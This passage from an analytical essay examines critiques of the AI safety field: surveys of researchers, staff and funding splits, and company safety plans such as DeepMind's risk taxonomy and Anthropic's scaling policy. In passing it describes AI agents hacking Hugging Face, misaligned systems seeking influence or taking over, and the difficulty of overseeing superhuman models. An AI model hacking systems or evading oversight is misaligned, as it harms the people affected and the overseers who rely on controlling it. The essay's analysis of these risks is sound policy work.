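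One interviewee came closest to the sufficiency view, suggesting that if the first five or so human-level systems were aligned, they might stop a sixth, unaligned one from taking over. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, doubted this. Even if the suggestion is right, the aligned systems would protect people only from a takeover by machines, and the inequality Belrose describes would remain.

These counts do not represent the field, because the interviewer chose people for their seniority, their varied opinions and backgrounds, and how easy they were to reach. One of them, Holly Elmore, campaigns for a pause in AI development and isn't an alignment researcher. Nobody from MIRI took part, although the interviewer approached several people there, so the interviews provide little information about the theorists many critics have in mind. At least seven of the 17 thought regulation important and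 two were unenthusiastic, but the other eight may have leaned either way, because not every topic came up in every conversation.

The interviews also contain some of the best testimony for the critics. Three interviewees said that AI safety had long underestimated public opinion and policy. By their account, most of the field used to consider governance a dead end and thought the only hope was to solve the technical problems and trust that whoever built the first AGI would use the solutions.

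That sounds like the sufficiency charge, or even denial, but whether it is depends on why researchers hold the attitude. Jamie Bernardi attributed it to mistrust of governments and too little faith in anyone's ability to coordinate. Researchers who give up on governments for those reasons have considered politics and are pessimistic about it. Elmore, less charitably, suspected that researchers unconsciously want the solution to be technical, because people like to think that the work they enjoy will also save the world. If she is right, asking researchers for their views would not reveal the problem, because they could sincerely say that politics matters and still have that desire.

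### Surveys of neighbouring questions

An older survey covers more people. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible, with a sixth option for anything else. Three of the five involve misaligned systems:

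- one hostile system that quickly takes over the world
- many systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence
- systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about

The other two are a war between humans that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI.

War and misuse each received between 15% and 18% on average, about the same as each misalignment scenario, and "other" received 25%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, so in 2020 the typical respondent thought that a catastrophe, if one happened, was as likely to happen some other way. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment researchers deny that AI risk is social and political. It also counts against the claim that solving alignment is sufficient to prevent catastrophe, at least where alignment means that a system does what its operator wants,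 because the operator may want to use it to win a war.

Respondents disagreed more widely than the averages show, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The published results also do not separate technical researchers from governance researchers, who would be expected to worry about wars. In the comments, Clarke and colleagues told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and said they had asked what might go wrong, not what to do about it. The survey could also understate how political the respondents' concerns were. Someone who expects a misaligned system to take over because two firms raced to release it would have counted as worried about misalignment.

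Newer surveys have not settled the question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives results from February 2026 for 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety who answered questions before a summit on existential security and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. A respondent could reach that figure by fearing machines, governments or both, so it does not show whether respondents deny that the risk is social and political. One reader also pointed out that people who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

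Two other surveys provide limited evidence. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that alignment researchers generally do not believe current research is on track to solve alignment. That gives them a reason to want laws or a slower pace, but it does not show what they think would happen if the research succeeded. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed experts about what the leading AI laboratories should do, and 51 of the 92 contacted responded. The respondents came from those laboratories, academia and civil society, and 98% agreed that the laboratories should submit to third-party audits and restrict how people use their models. Restrictions on use make most sense to someone who thinks a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands. But these are duties for companies, so a respondent could support them and still expect nothing useful from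 governments.

Surveys of AI experts in general are weak evidence of what alignment researchers think. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

We could easily test whether alignment researchers think alignment is sufficient to prevent catastrophe by asking them how likely an AI catastrophe would still be if every advanced AI system reliably did what its operator intended. Anyone who believes that alignment in this sense is sufficient should give a number close to zero. Repeating the question for systems that act for the good of everyone would show how far the answers depend on the definition of alignment.

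### Acknowledgement, and its limits

Some researchers have gone beyond acknowledging the politics and tried to bring it into technical work. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes two such projects from the Stanford workshop that Seth Lazar helped run in November 2023. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, presented a study in which focus groups from four marginalised sections of American society discussed how a language model should behave. The researchers turned the discussions into rules, which differed in important ways from rules written by developers. Deep Ganguli, of Anthropic, presented a project in which 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a model and voted on them. The model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias.

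People who run such projects evidently think it matters whose values a system follows. The audience questioned whether a leading AI developer's study could make the result legitimate, and the speakers acknowledged doubts about whether private companies should run democratic projects at all. Evgeny Morozov's complaint about solutionism would fit here, because a company may recognise a political question and then turn it into a data-collection problem that it can solve by itself. That would be a reasonable criticism of the projects, but it would not show that anyone involved denies that AI risk is social and political.

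Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of MIT, derived a political conclusion from alignment theory. Suppose an agent cares about several independent features of the world but can only give an AI system a measure that covers some of them. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimizes this measure far enough produces arbitrarily bad results for the agent, because it keeps sacrificing the missing features to improve the others. If each feature matters to a different person, the same mathematics implies that anyone the measure omits will eventually be worse off than before.

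For example, suppose a town lets an AI system set its traffic lights to minimise the time drivers spend waiting. Every second of crossing time for pedestrians makes drivers wait longer, so the system keeps shortening the crossings until nobody can get across. The pedestrians lose something they had, which is worse than missing out on a benefit. Some members of the audience replied that the proof depends on the features being independent, so it may not apply to real systems. For instance, if drivers also need to cross the road after they park, even a measure built around drivers would favour keeping the crossings.

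Other researchers have made the point without mathematics. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) told fellow researchers that AI safety "is not purely a technical problem", because developers lack the incentive to invest enough in something that is expensive and a common good. He also said it was important to remind them of this, which suggests he thought they might forget.

The research agenda by Curtis and colleagues came mostly from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Seven of its fifteen proposals concern governance, including liability law, support for whistleblowers and democratic decisions about AI across borders. Curtis and colleagues left out proposals that required no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That rule is sensible for a research agenda, but it shows how easily bracketing happens, since even people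 who set out to include politics dropped some of the most direct political remedies.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities, likewise includes work on society's resilience to AI alongside methods for building and checking systems. Its planning committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists concerned about AI risk.

This evidence shows that some alignment researchers acknowledge that AI risk is social and political, but it is much weaker evidence of how common that view is. A workshop on sociotechnical safety attracts people who already care about the subject. The sources also overlap. Krueger gave the FAR AI interview and the talk and co-wrote the research agenda, so all three partly reflect one person's views.

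Researchers can also recognise some political questions and miss others. At the Stanford workshop, Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that alignment research often presupposes a single set of human desires for AI to match, although people disagree about what those desires are. Hadfield similarly complained in her FAR AI interview that researchers with technical backgrounds often assume everyone shares some common-sense "human values". A researcher who talks about arms races could still make this mistake. Statements about races and regulators therefore refute the claim that alignment researchers ignore politics altogether, but not the claim that they ignore the politics in their own definition of alignment's goal.

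### Who thinks alignment is enough?

*Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (Casper, 2025) addresses the sufficiency charge directly, arguing that the AI safety community should put building institutions ahead of technical alignment. Stephen Casper, himself a technical researcher at MIT who helped coordinate the writing of *The Singapore Consensus*, argues that alignment could be sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe came from systemic effects and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He also calls conflating alignment with safety "a pervasive mistake".

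Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, denied in the comments that people working on technical alignment generally believe solving it would be enough. He wrote that he and Nate Soares of MIRI often bring up the non-technical obstacles in public, and that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races "all the time these days". He asked Casper whom specifically he was arguing against.

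Byrnes himself suggested one possible exception, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He joked that he would happily declare Amodei outside the AI safety community by a "no true Scotsman" argument, which protects a generalisation by refusing to count the exceptions. But Anthropic employs many alignment researchers, so a claim about the field that holds only if Amodei is excluded is weaker than it first looks.

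He clearly does not hold the sufficiency view. He wrote that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both work out how to build it safely and make sure that the relevant people follow the instructions. He thought all three were very hard. Both options are partly political, because a permanent ban and safety instructions would both need enforcement.

Casper did not name anyone, but he did say he thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. Byrnes expected future systems to be much harder to align than present ones. This disagreement about engineering could explain much of the quarrel. Two people can agree completely about corporate races and weak regulators and still divide a budget differently if one thinks the technical problem is nearly solved and the other thinks work on it has hardly begun. Byrnes suggested that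 the essay should have been split into one arguing that alignment is easy, which he would have disagreed with, and another arguing that institutions are failing, which he would have agreed with.

His question can be answered, though, partly from the same thread. Another commenter wrote that once people can control or align powerful AI, the prospects for coordination and institutions change completely, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. This is close to the sufficiency view, but the commenter granted that handing control to AI successors would not be purely technical and that many social problems would come up. Like the invented researcher Ruth, the commenter sees the political problems and expects aligned AI to solve them. That assumes coordination fails mainly because people aren't intelligent enough. But two firms that release early because each fears the other may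 understand their situation perfectly well and still have no way to hold each other to an agreement.

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum called alignment "an ML problem", meaning a problem in machine learning, to contrast machine learning with abstract mathematics. The post argued that too many researchers were working on proofs and decision theory when they could be running experiments on real models. This was a claim about which kind of technical research to do, and it left open whether AI risk is also social and political.

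The post also contains a fair amount of politics. Its author expected society to respond forcefully to AI once people noticed the danger, as it had to COVID, and worried that uncertainty about safety might mean holding a system back when competition with China called for releasing it. But the author did not discuss who gives the orders. He or she described the technical goal as getting AI systems to do whatever a human operator tells them, and never considered what the operator might ask for.

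That would be ordinary bracketing if the post were only about research priorities. But the author also expressed optimism about AI risk in general, mostly because they thought alignment was solvable. An argument for optimism about the whole risk should consider bad operators, so the post leans towards the sufficiency view without stating it.

A comment below it goes further. One reader objected that alignment might be impossible because people, companies and states want different things. Another replied that a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still turn out acceptably for humanity. This is nearly the pure sufficiency view, because it implies that it matters fairly little who operates the system. The commenter allowed one likely exception, a system built to maximise profit. That exception is large because companies are building most of these systems,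 and preventing anyone from building a profit-maximising one would be a political task.

Some people do hold something like the view described in the sufficiency charge, though Byrnes was probably right that it is not the general view. None of these three denies that AI risk is social and political. Two of them also wrote forum comments, which show that the opinion exists but not how many researchers share it.

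### From words to conduct

When Byrnes denied that his colleagues held the sufficiency view, Casper answered that he was talking about what people did, not what they said. He thought large portions of the AI safety community "act this way", including most people who work on deception by AI systems, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable alignment (the search for methods that keep working as systems become more capable).

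Byrnes replied that this must be a different community from the one he knew. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI rejects the belief that alignment is enough, as do many staff at the funder Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and Britain's AI Security Institute, and people at Anthropic and DeepMind with "alignment" in their job titles. He also argued that Casper's reply was circular. If the community is defined as the people who do technical alignment work, then criticizing its members for doing that work only criticizes them for fitting the definition.

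The circularity objection is correct. By the same method, someone could define the medical profession as surgeons and then accuse it of neglecting everything except surgery. A critic can avoid this circularity by identifying the community another way, such as by who attends certain conferences or receives money from certain funders, and then looking at what those people do.

But Byrnes's definition has the opposite problem. His list includes a funder, a careers adviser and a government institute, all of which do policy work, so the definition almost guarantees that the community will look political. Both men were also relying on impressions. The research group CaML, which polled people on disputed questions in alignment, wrote in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that the people it had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the community stood.

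Some actions are better evidence of a person's beliefs than their words, but others are not. An action is evidence of a belief to the extent that people without the belief would be less likely to take it. Suppose, for illustration, that eight in ten people who think alignment is sufficient would take a technical job, and that seven in ten people with the same training who think it is insufficient would too. Learning that someone has a technical job would then be weak evidence that they think alignment is sufficient, since it would multiply the odds by only 8/7.

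Donations are more revealing, because a person trained in mathematics can give money to a policy institute as easily as to a laboratory. If one in ten people who hold the sufficiency view would give mainly to governance, compared with five in ten of those who don't, then such a gift cuts the odds that the donor holds that view by a factor of five. One commenter under Casper's essay worked on technical safety because of comparative advantage, meaning their skills were most useful there, but gave almost all their donations to AI governance. They thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position. One donor does not establish that, but records of many researchers' donations might.

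Enough statements of belief can refute a generalisation about what alignment researchers think, and those collected here make the denial charge look false of the field as a whole. But they can't show how much weight a researcher gives to politics when choosing a project, or whether an employer considers politics at all. Byrnes accepted the shift from beliefs to conduct and pointed out that MIRI had moved from technical alignment to governance. He also guessed that Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours put about as much effort into governance and outreach as into technical alignment, though he said he didn't know the ratios.

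In his last reply, Casper said he was addressing "a specific audience (e.g. the frontier companies and allies)" that focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. This is the priority charge, aimed at a much narrower group than the AI safety community.

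## Does AI safety give technical work too much weight?

Casper's last reply combines a factual claim, that a large share of the effort goes into technical work, with a judgment that some of this effort would do more good elsewhere. Staff numbers and budgets can support only the factual claim.

### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a head count from September 2025, estimates that 604 full-time-equivalent staff work in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical areas such as policy, governance and advocacy, which makes the field about 55% technical. The author listed known organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and made an "intuitive guess" at its staff numbers.

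In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, or 75% technical. The technical share seems to have fallen by about 20 points in three years, but part of the fall may come from a more thorough search, since the newer count covers more organisations.

The count is rough. One reader found an organisation listed twice, and another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 the author counted. The author also acknowledged leaving out company staff who spend only some of their time on safety. A third reader noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true number of technical staff today might be 50 to 100% higher. If so, and if the non-technical figure needs no similar correction, the technical share is between 64% and 71%. The author replied that some of the revision came from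 a cruder model of past staffing, which wouldn't affect the present total.

These errors matter less than the decision about whom to count. Four defensible ways of drawing the boundary give four different answers:

| Who counts | Technical | Other | Technical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the published count | 604 | 500 | 55% |
| Technical staff only | 604 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone except the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute | 604 | 420 | 59% |
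| Everyone, with people who test models counted as governance staff | 504 | 600 | 46% |

The 100% figure follows from the Engineering Conception of AI safety, which excludes governance proposals by definition. The 59% figure leaves out 80 people at a European Union office and two research institutes because many of them may not consider themselves part of AI safety.

The 46% comes from moving the 100 people the author lists under evaluations to the other column. These people, at METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, do technical work, but much of it informs governments and the public about what a model can do.

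### Following the money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its September 2026 piece, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, covers a wider category that also includes security and fieldbuilding (training, events and career support that bring people into the field). That category grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

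Calculating the technical share of funding also requires a total that includes governance. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at $409 million. Technical grants make up 38% of that, or 86% if all security and fieldbuilding money is counted as technical. The true share is presumably in between, since fieldbuilding can include both a course for engineers and a fellowship for legislative staff. This range is rough because it combines separate tallies, and Manifund warns that Coefficient Giving's public database understates its AI giving.

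Individual grants can support opposite conclusions about whether Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, favours technical work. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). But in 2019 the funder committed $55 million to founding a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited projects in law, policy and international coordination.

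Some smaller donors lean towards institutional work. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres among his priorities. The fund granted about $64 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit whose only named AI programme is on governance, planned to give up to $100 million across its causes, according to Manifund. Together, the two would still give much less than Coefficient Giving.

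*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one person's dataset of events and grants, records $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023, so technical work received 57% of the combined amount. Governance had received only $0.4 million in 2018. But the largest funding category in the dataset, at $326 million over all years, is again fieldbuilding, which here includes a British government taskforce. The dataset also classes about 60% of recorded events since 2024 as technical, but this is weaker evidence because the author warns that event counts reflect how thorough the search was.

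### What the papers can show

Two studies of the research literature offer evidence on how technical AI safety is, though they may not settle the question. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They found 2,666 candidates in searches of two databases that ended on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following up 11 influential papers. They wanted to show that AI safety covers more than existential risk. The most common concern in their sample was fairly mundane: systems that fail on noisy or unusual data.

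Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types, such as adversarial attacks and lack of monitoring. None of the eight is a race between firms or a weak regulator. This is weak evidence for the critics, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms. A paper on liability law would probably fail that test, so the sample is a poor guide to how many such papers exist. They also left out forum posts and most preprints, where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

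Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 6,442, by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

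This measures who writes with whom. An ethics paper may present an algorithm for removing bias, and a safety paper may propose an audit law, so the line between the camps doesn't separate technical from institutional work. Most of the conferences are also about machine learning, so one would expect technical papers from both camps. The camps are also less separate than 83.1% suggests, since just over half of those authors had used keywords from both sides across their papers. To measure technical emphasis, researchers would need to include law and policy journals in the sample and sort each paper by the remedy it proposes.

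### How the field came to look like this

Most of the estimates put technical work at somewhat more than half of the total. Training may explain part of this. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Their summer project became MATS, which started with five fellows and now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS reports that over 80% of its former scholars work full-time in AI safety and security. A field that recruits through a programme like this will tend to become technical even if nobody decides that it should.

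guneyulasturker (2025), in *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a common view that the talent pipeline became "over-optimized for researchers". The post gives no figures. The complaint also isn't quite the priority charge, because policy institutes employ researchers too, and the people in short supply might be managers, campaigners or founders.

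Journalists have offered insularity as another explanation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small circle of donors, most with ties to effective altruism, who pay for much of the field's research and training. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Many of the researchers live, work and socialise together around San Francisco and London. A few ideas can dominate such a community without much outside criticism. Dan Hendrycks, for instance, blames the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

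That example concerns a fashion within technical research. Insularity explains why researchers might make the same mistake together, but not why the mistake would be too much engineering. An insular community could just as easily become fixated on treaties, and donors in the same circle also fund GovAI. The way a division of effort came about doesn't show that the division is wrong, but it does remove one reason to trust it, namely that someone had worked out where the next person could do the most good.

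### What "too much" would mean

Whether technical work gets too much weight depends on its marginal value, meaning how much good the next dollar or researcher would do there compared with elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's ideal is that an additional dollar should do roughly as much good in any of its funds, and that money should be moved between them if it doesn't. A 55% technical share might be too high, too low or right by that standard.

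Suppose a safe outcome requires both a working method for aligning AI and its adoption by everyone who builds powerful systems. Suppose also that the probability of finding a method is 0.5 and the probability of adoption once it exists is 0.2. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. Raising the probability of finding a method by ten percentage points increases the chance of success to 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. Raising the probability of adoption by the same amount increases it to 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. The increase in adoption helps more because it is multiplied by 0.5 rather than 0.2.

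This is the most persuasive form of the priority charge, but it assumes that a ten-point improvement costs the same for the method as for adoption. Suppose ten points on the method cost $100 million and ten points on adoption cost $400 million. Each $100 million then adds 0.02 to the chance of success if spent on the method and about 0.0125 if spent on adoption, so technical work is the better buy. The two are equally good if ten points on adoption cost $250 million. A critic who shows that institutions are the weaker link therefore still has to compare the costs of improvement, which is hard because nobody can quote a reliable price for changing the behaviour of governments or rival firms.

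Marginal comparisons also depend on which options a funder considers. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped to start an organisation. A funder that compares only the proposals it has already received may find the policy ones weak because nobody has yet built the institutes that would write better ones. Oskar, the invented grantmaker who can't judge political proposals, might never discover that those institutes were missing.

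The illustration also leaves out what people do with aligned systems. If there is a 0.5 chance that whoever controls them uses them tolerably well, the chance of success falls to 0.05. Raising the chance that the method works by ten percentage points then adds 0.01 to the chance of success. The same increase adds 0.025 if it goes to adoption and 0.01 if it goes to good use. Preventing a coup by people with obedient AI, which is a political task, would therefore be worth as much as improving the alignment method.

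### Specialists and their excuses

A defender can reply that no field has to do everything. Chemists who develop vaccines aren't faulted for leaving others to run the clinics that give them. On this view, the relevant effort includes the work of legislators, regulators, courts and campaigners, most of whom are never counted as AI safety staff, and the world's effort may lean much less towards technical work than the field's does.

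The division-of-labour reply is good if other people are doing the non-technical work. There is some evidence that they are, since *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* credits the European AI Office with 50 people, as many as the largest technical team on its list. But officials can't do their part if they don't know it is theirs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after an attack apparently inspired by writing about AI doom, suggests that a technical community warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. If that is right, the technical researchers were relying on political organisers who didn't yet exist.

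Comparative advantage is a narrower defence. It can justify one researcher's choice of job, as it did for the donor who commented on Casper's essay and did technical work but donated to governance work. It works less well for people who run training programmes, because they help decide whether new recruits know machine learning or administrative law.

Some technical work also serves regulation. If a law requires companies to test their models, someone has to develop the tests and the tools inspectors need to check the results. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that a technical laboratory plans to double its research staff and start a technical governance team that would work with policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union. In the original two-factor illustration, a test that added five points to the method and five to adoption would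 raise the chance of success to 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.14. That is a larger gain than adding ten points to the method alone, but a smaller one than adding ten points to adoption.

The reply applies only to tests that regulators use. A company can publish good results from a voluntary test and argue that they make a law unnecessary, which is close to Morozov's worry that a quick fix reduces support for a slower reform. A test helps regulation only if a regulator has asked for it, relied on it or refused a release because of it.

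### How nearly solved is alignment?

Researchers differ widely on how likely the method is to work, and in 2026 they were arguing openly about it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

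The optimists have two main reasons. First, models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they absorb a fair understanding of human values before anyone tries to instil them. Second, developers have released gradually better models, so they can study their mistakes and try again, whereas researchers once feared they would have to succeed at the first attempt.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, answers that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, agree that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. A method that depends on humans checking a model's work may fail once they can't follow it. The optimists' evidence comes from models that people can still more or less check, so it can't show that the same methods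 will work on smarter ones.

This disagreement can reverse the priority charge. Keeping the chance of adoption at 0.2, the two-factor illustration gives:

| Chance that a method works | Gain from ten points on the method | Gain from ten points on adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At equal cost, technical work is the better choice only if finding a method that works is less likely than getting it adopted. Someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's confidence should find a technical majority hard to defend, while a pessimist may conclude that those 604 people are far too few.

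Neither optimism nor pessimism about alignment settles the matter alone, however. If alignment is so cheap that every company adopts it anyway, governance work can do little to increase adoption. A deep pessimist may think that even $1 billion would barely improve the alignment method, and prefer to spend the money on stopping anyone from building superhuman systems, so that no method is needed.

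Several people in the dispute also think that both technical work and political action matter, though the slogans present them as alternatives. Stuart Russell thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Greenblatt, who thinks the hardest technical problem remains unsolved, estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

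Since then, OpenAI agents have hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Greenblatt helped investigate the incident, according to Coefficient Giving. It is a reason to be less confident in how well present methods work, and to doubt that companies will reliably use and enforce the safeguards they have. It therefore strengthens the case for both technical work and institutions, but doesn't show which should get additional funding.

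## Which version fits the safety teams inside AI companies?

Casper narrowed his target to the frontier companies and their allies, which hire most of their safety staff for technical work. These staff will write technical papers whatever they think of regulators, as the invented researcher Paul does. Their beliefs are relevant to the denial version of the charge. The other three versions mainly concern their employer's plan: what the company relies on to keep its systems safe, how it divides its money, and what it tells legislators.

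### What Google DeepMind left out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing AI from severely harming humanity. It distinguishes four kinds of risk and offers a strategy for two.

| Risk | What happens | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user gets the system to do harm that its developer did not intend | Covered |
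| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | Covered |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | Left out, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it | Left out, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions |

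The paper treats structural risks as "out of scope". It calls them "a much bigger category", often with a different remedy for each risk, and says they are much harder for an AI developer to address. It also describes technical solutions as "only half of the picture", to be paired with effective governance, and warns that competition could start a race to the bottom on safety. The paper therefore brackets structural risks without denying or minimizing them, and it doesn't claim that technical solutions are sufficient. One of its core contributors, Victoria Krakovna, also co-wrote the sociotechnical research agenda by Curtis and colleagues.

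The four definitions don't cover every case, though. They leave out one in which the head of an AI company orders an obedient model to help him seize control of a government. The developer intends the harm, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. The model knows what it is doing, so it is not a mistake. Changing one man's behaviour would prevent the coup, so it isn't a structural risk either. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive, so they haven't contradicted themselves. But their own employer is the danger in the missing case, and employees are badly placed to raise it.

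### When a narrow remit becomes solutionism

An AI company's safety team can limit itself to technical problems if someone else in the company takes up the questions it leaves out and can delay a release. If nobody can, technical fixes are the company's only answer to the risks, and the team's work is part of a bad plan. The team may do the same work in either case, so to tell which case applies, one would ask who handles the remaining questions and whether that person can delay a release.

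Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took up the questions in a proposal for regulation he published in July 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all wrote remarkably similar prescriptions within five weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. But such tests mostly help with misuse and misalignment, because they examine one model at a time. A company could support a testing law and still have no plan for the race with its rivals.

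Even the technical part of the plan failed for OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Snoswell used this plan as his main example of technologists who think technology is enough. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that managing the risks would require, among other things, new institutions for governance, and it separated the team's machine-learning task from related sociotechnical problems. OpenAI's stated position was therefore not the sufficiency view.

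The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The priority charge fits this episode badly because, by Leike's account, products were crowding out technical safety work. But the episode helps critics who say that technical work depends on institutions, because nothing outside OpenAI obliged it to keep its promise to the team.

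### Rules for everyone or restraint by one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

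The new condition makes sense only to someone who takes structural risk seriously. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may set the pace. So the change counts against the denial and sufficiency charges, since the policy now implies that Anthropic's own safeguards can't secure a good outcome. The policy's defenders add that a company can prepare the ground for laws by publishing risk reports and inviting outside evaluators. That may be right, but it leaves Anthropic relying on rules that mostly don't exist yet. The priority charge then depends on how much the company does to bring them about.

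Employees made a similar argument on 28 July, when 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A day later Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

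This is the best available evidence about what company staff believe, and it is hard to reconcile with denial. But it is a petition, which people sign if they agree with it, and the total doesn't show how many signatories work on safety. The letter is also cautious about timing. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, the signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time". OpenAI's statement of support, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A legislator could agree with every word and pass nothing this year, so the letter doesn't refute the ordering charge. However, it asks governments to build the tools before anyone needs them, which is the opposite of telling them to wait.

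The reasons people give for slowing down also differ. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the world may have to slow AI development so that society has time "to harden" against new capabilities. He said this after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Hospitals, banks and governments would have to do this hardening themselves, even if AI models were perfectly aligned.

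Amodei has mostly wanted the time for something else. As Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Present models are "an almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. He thought that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His plan had three steps:

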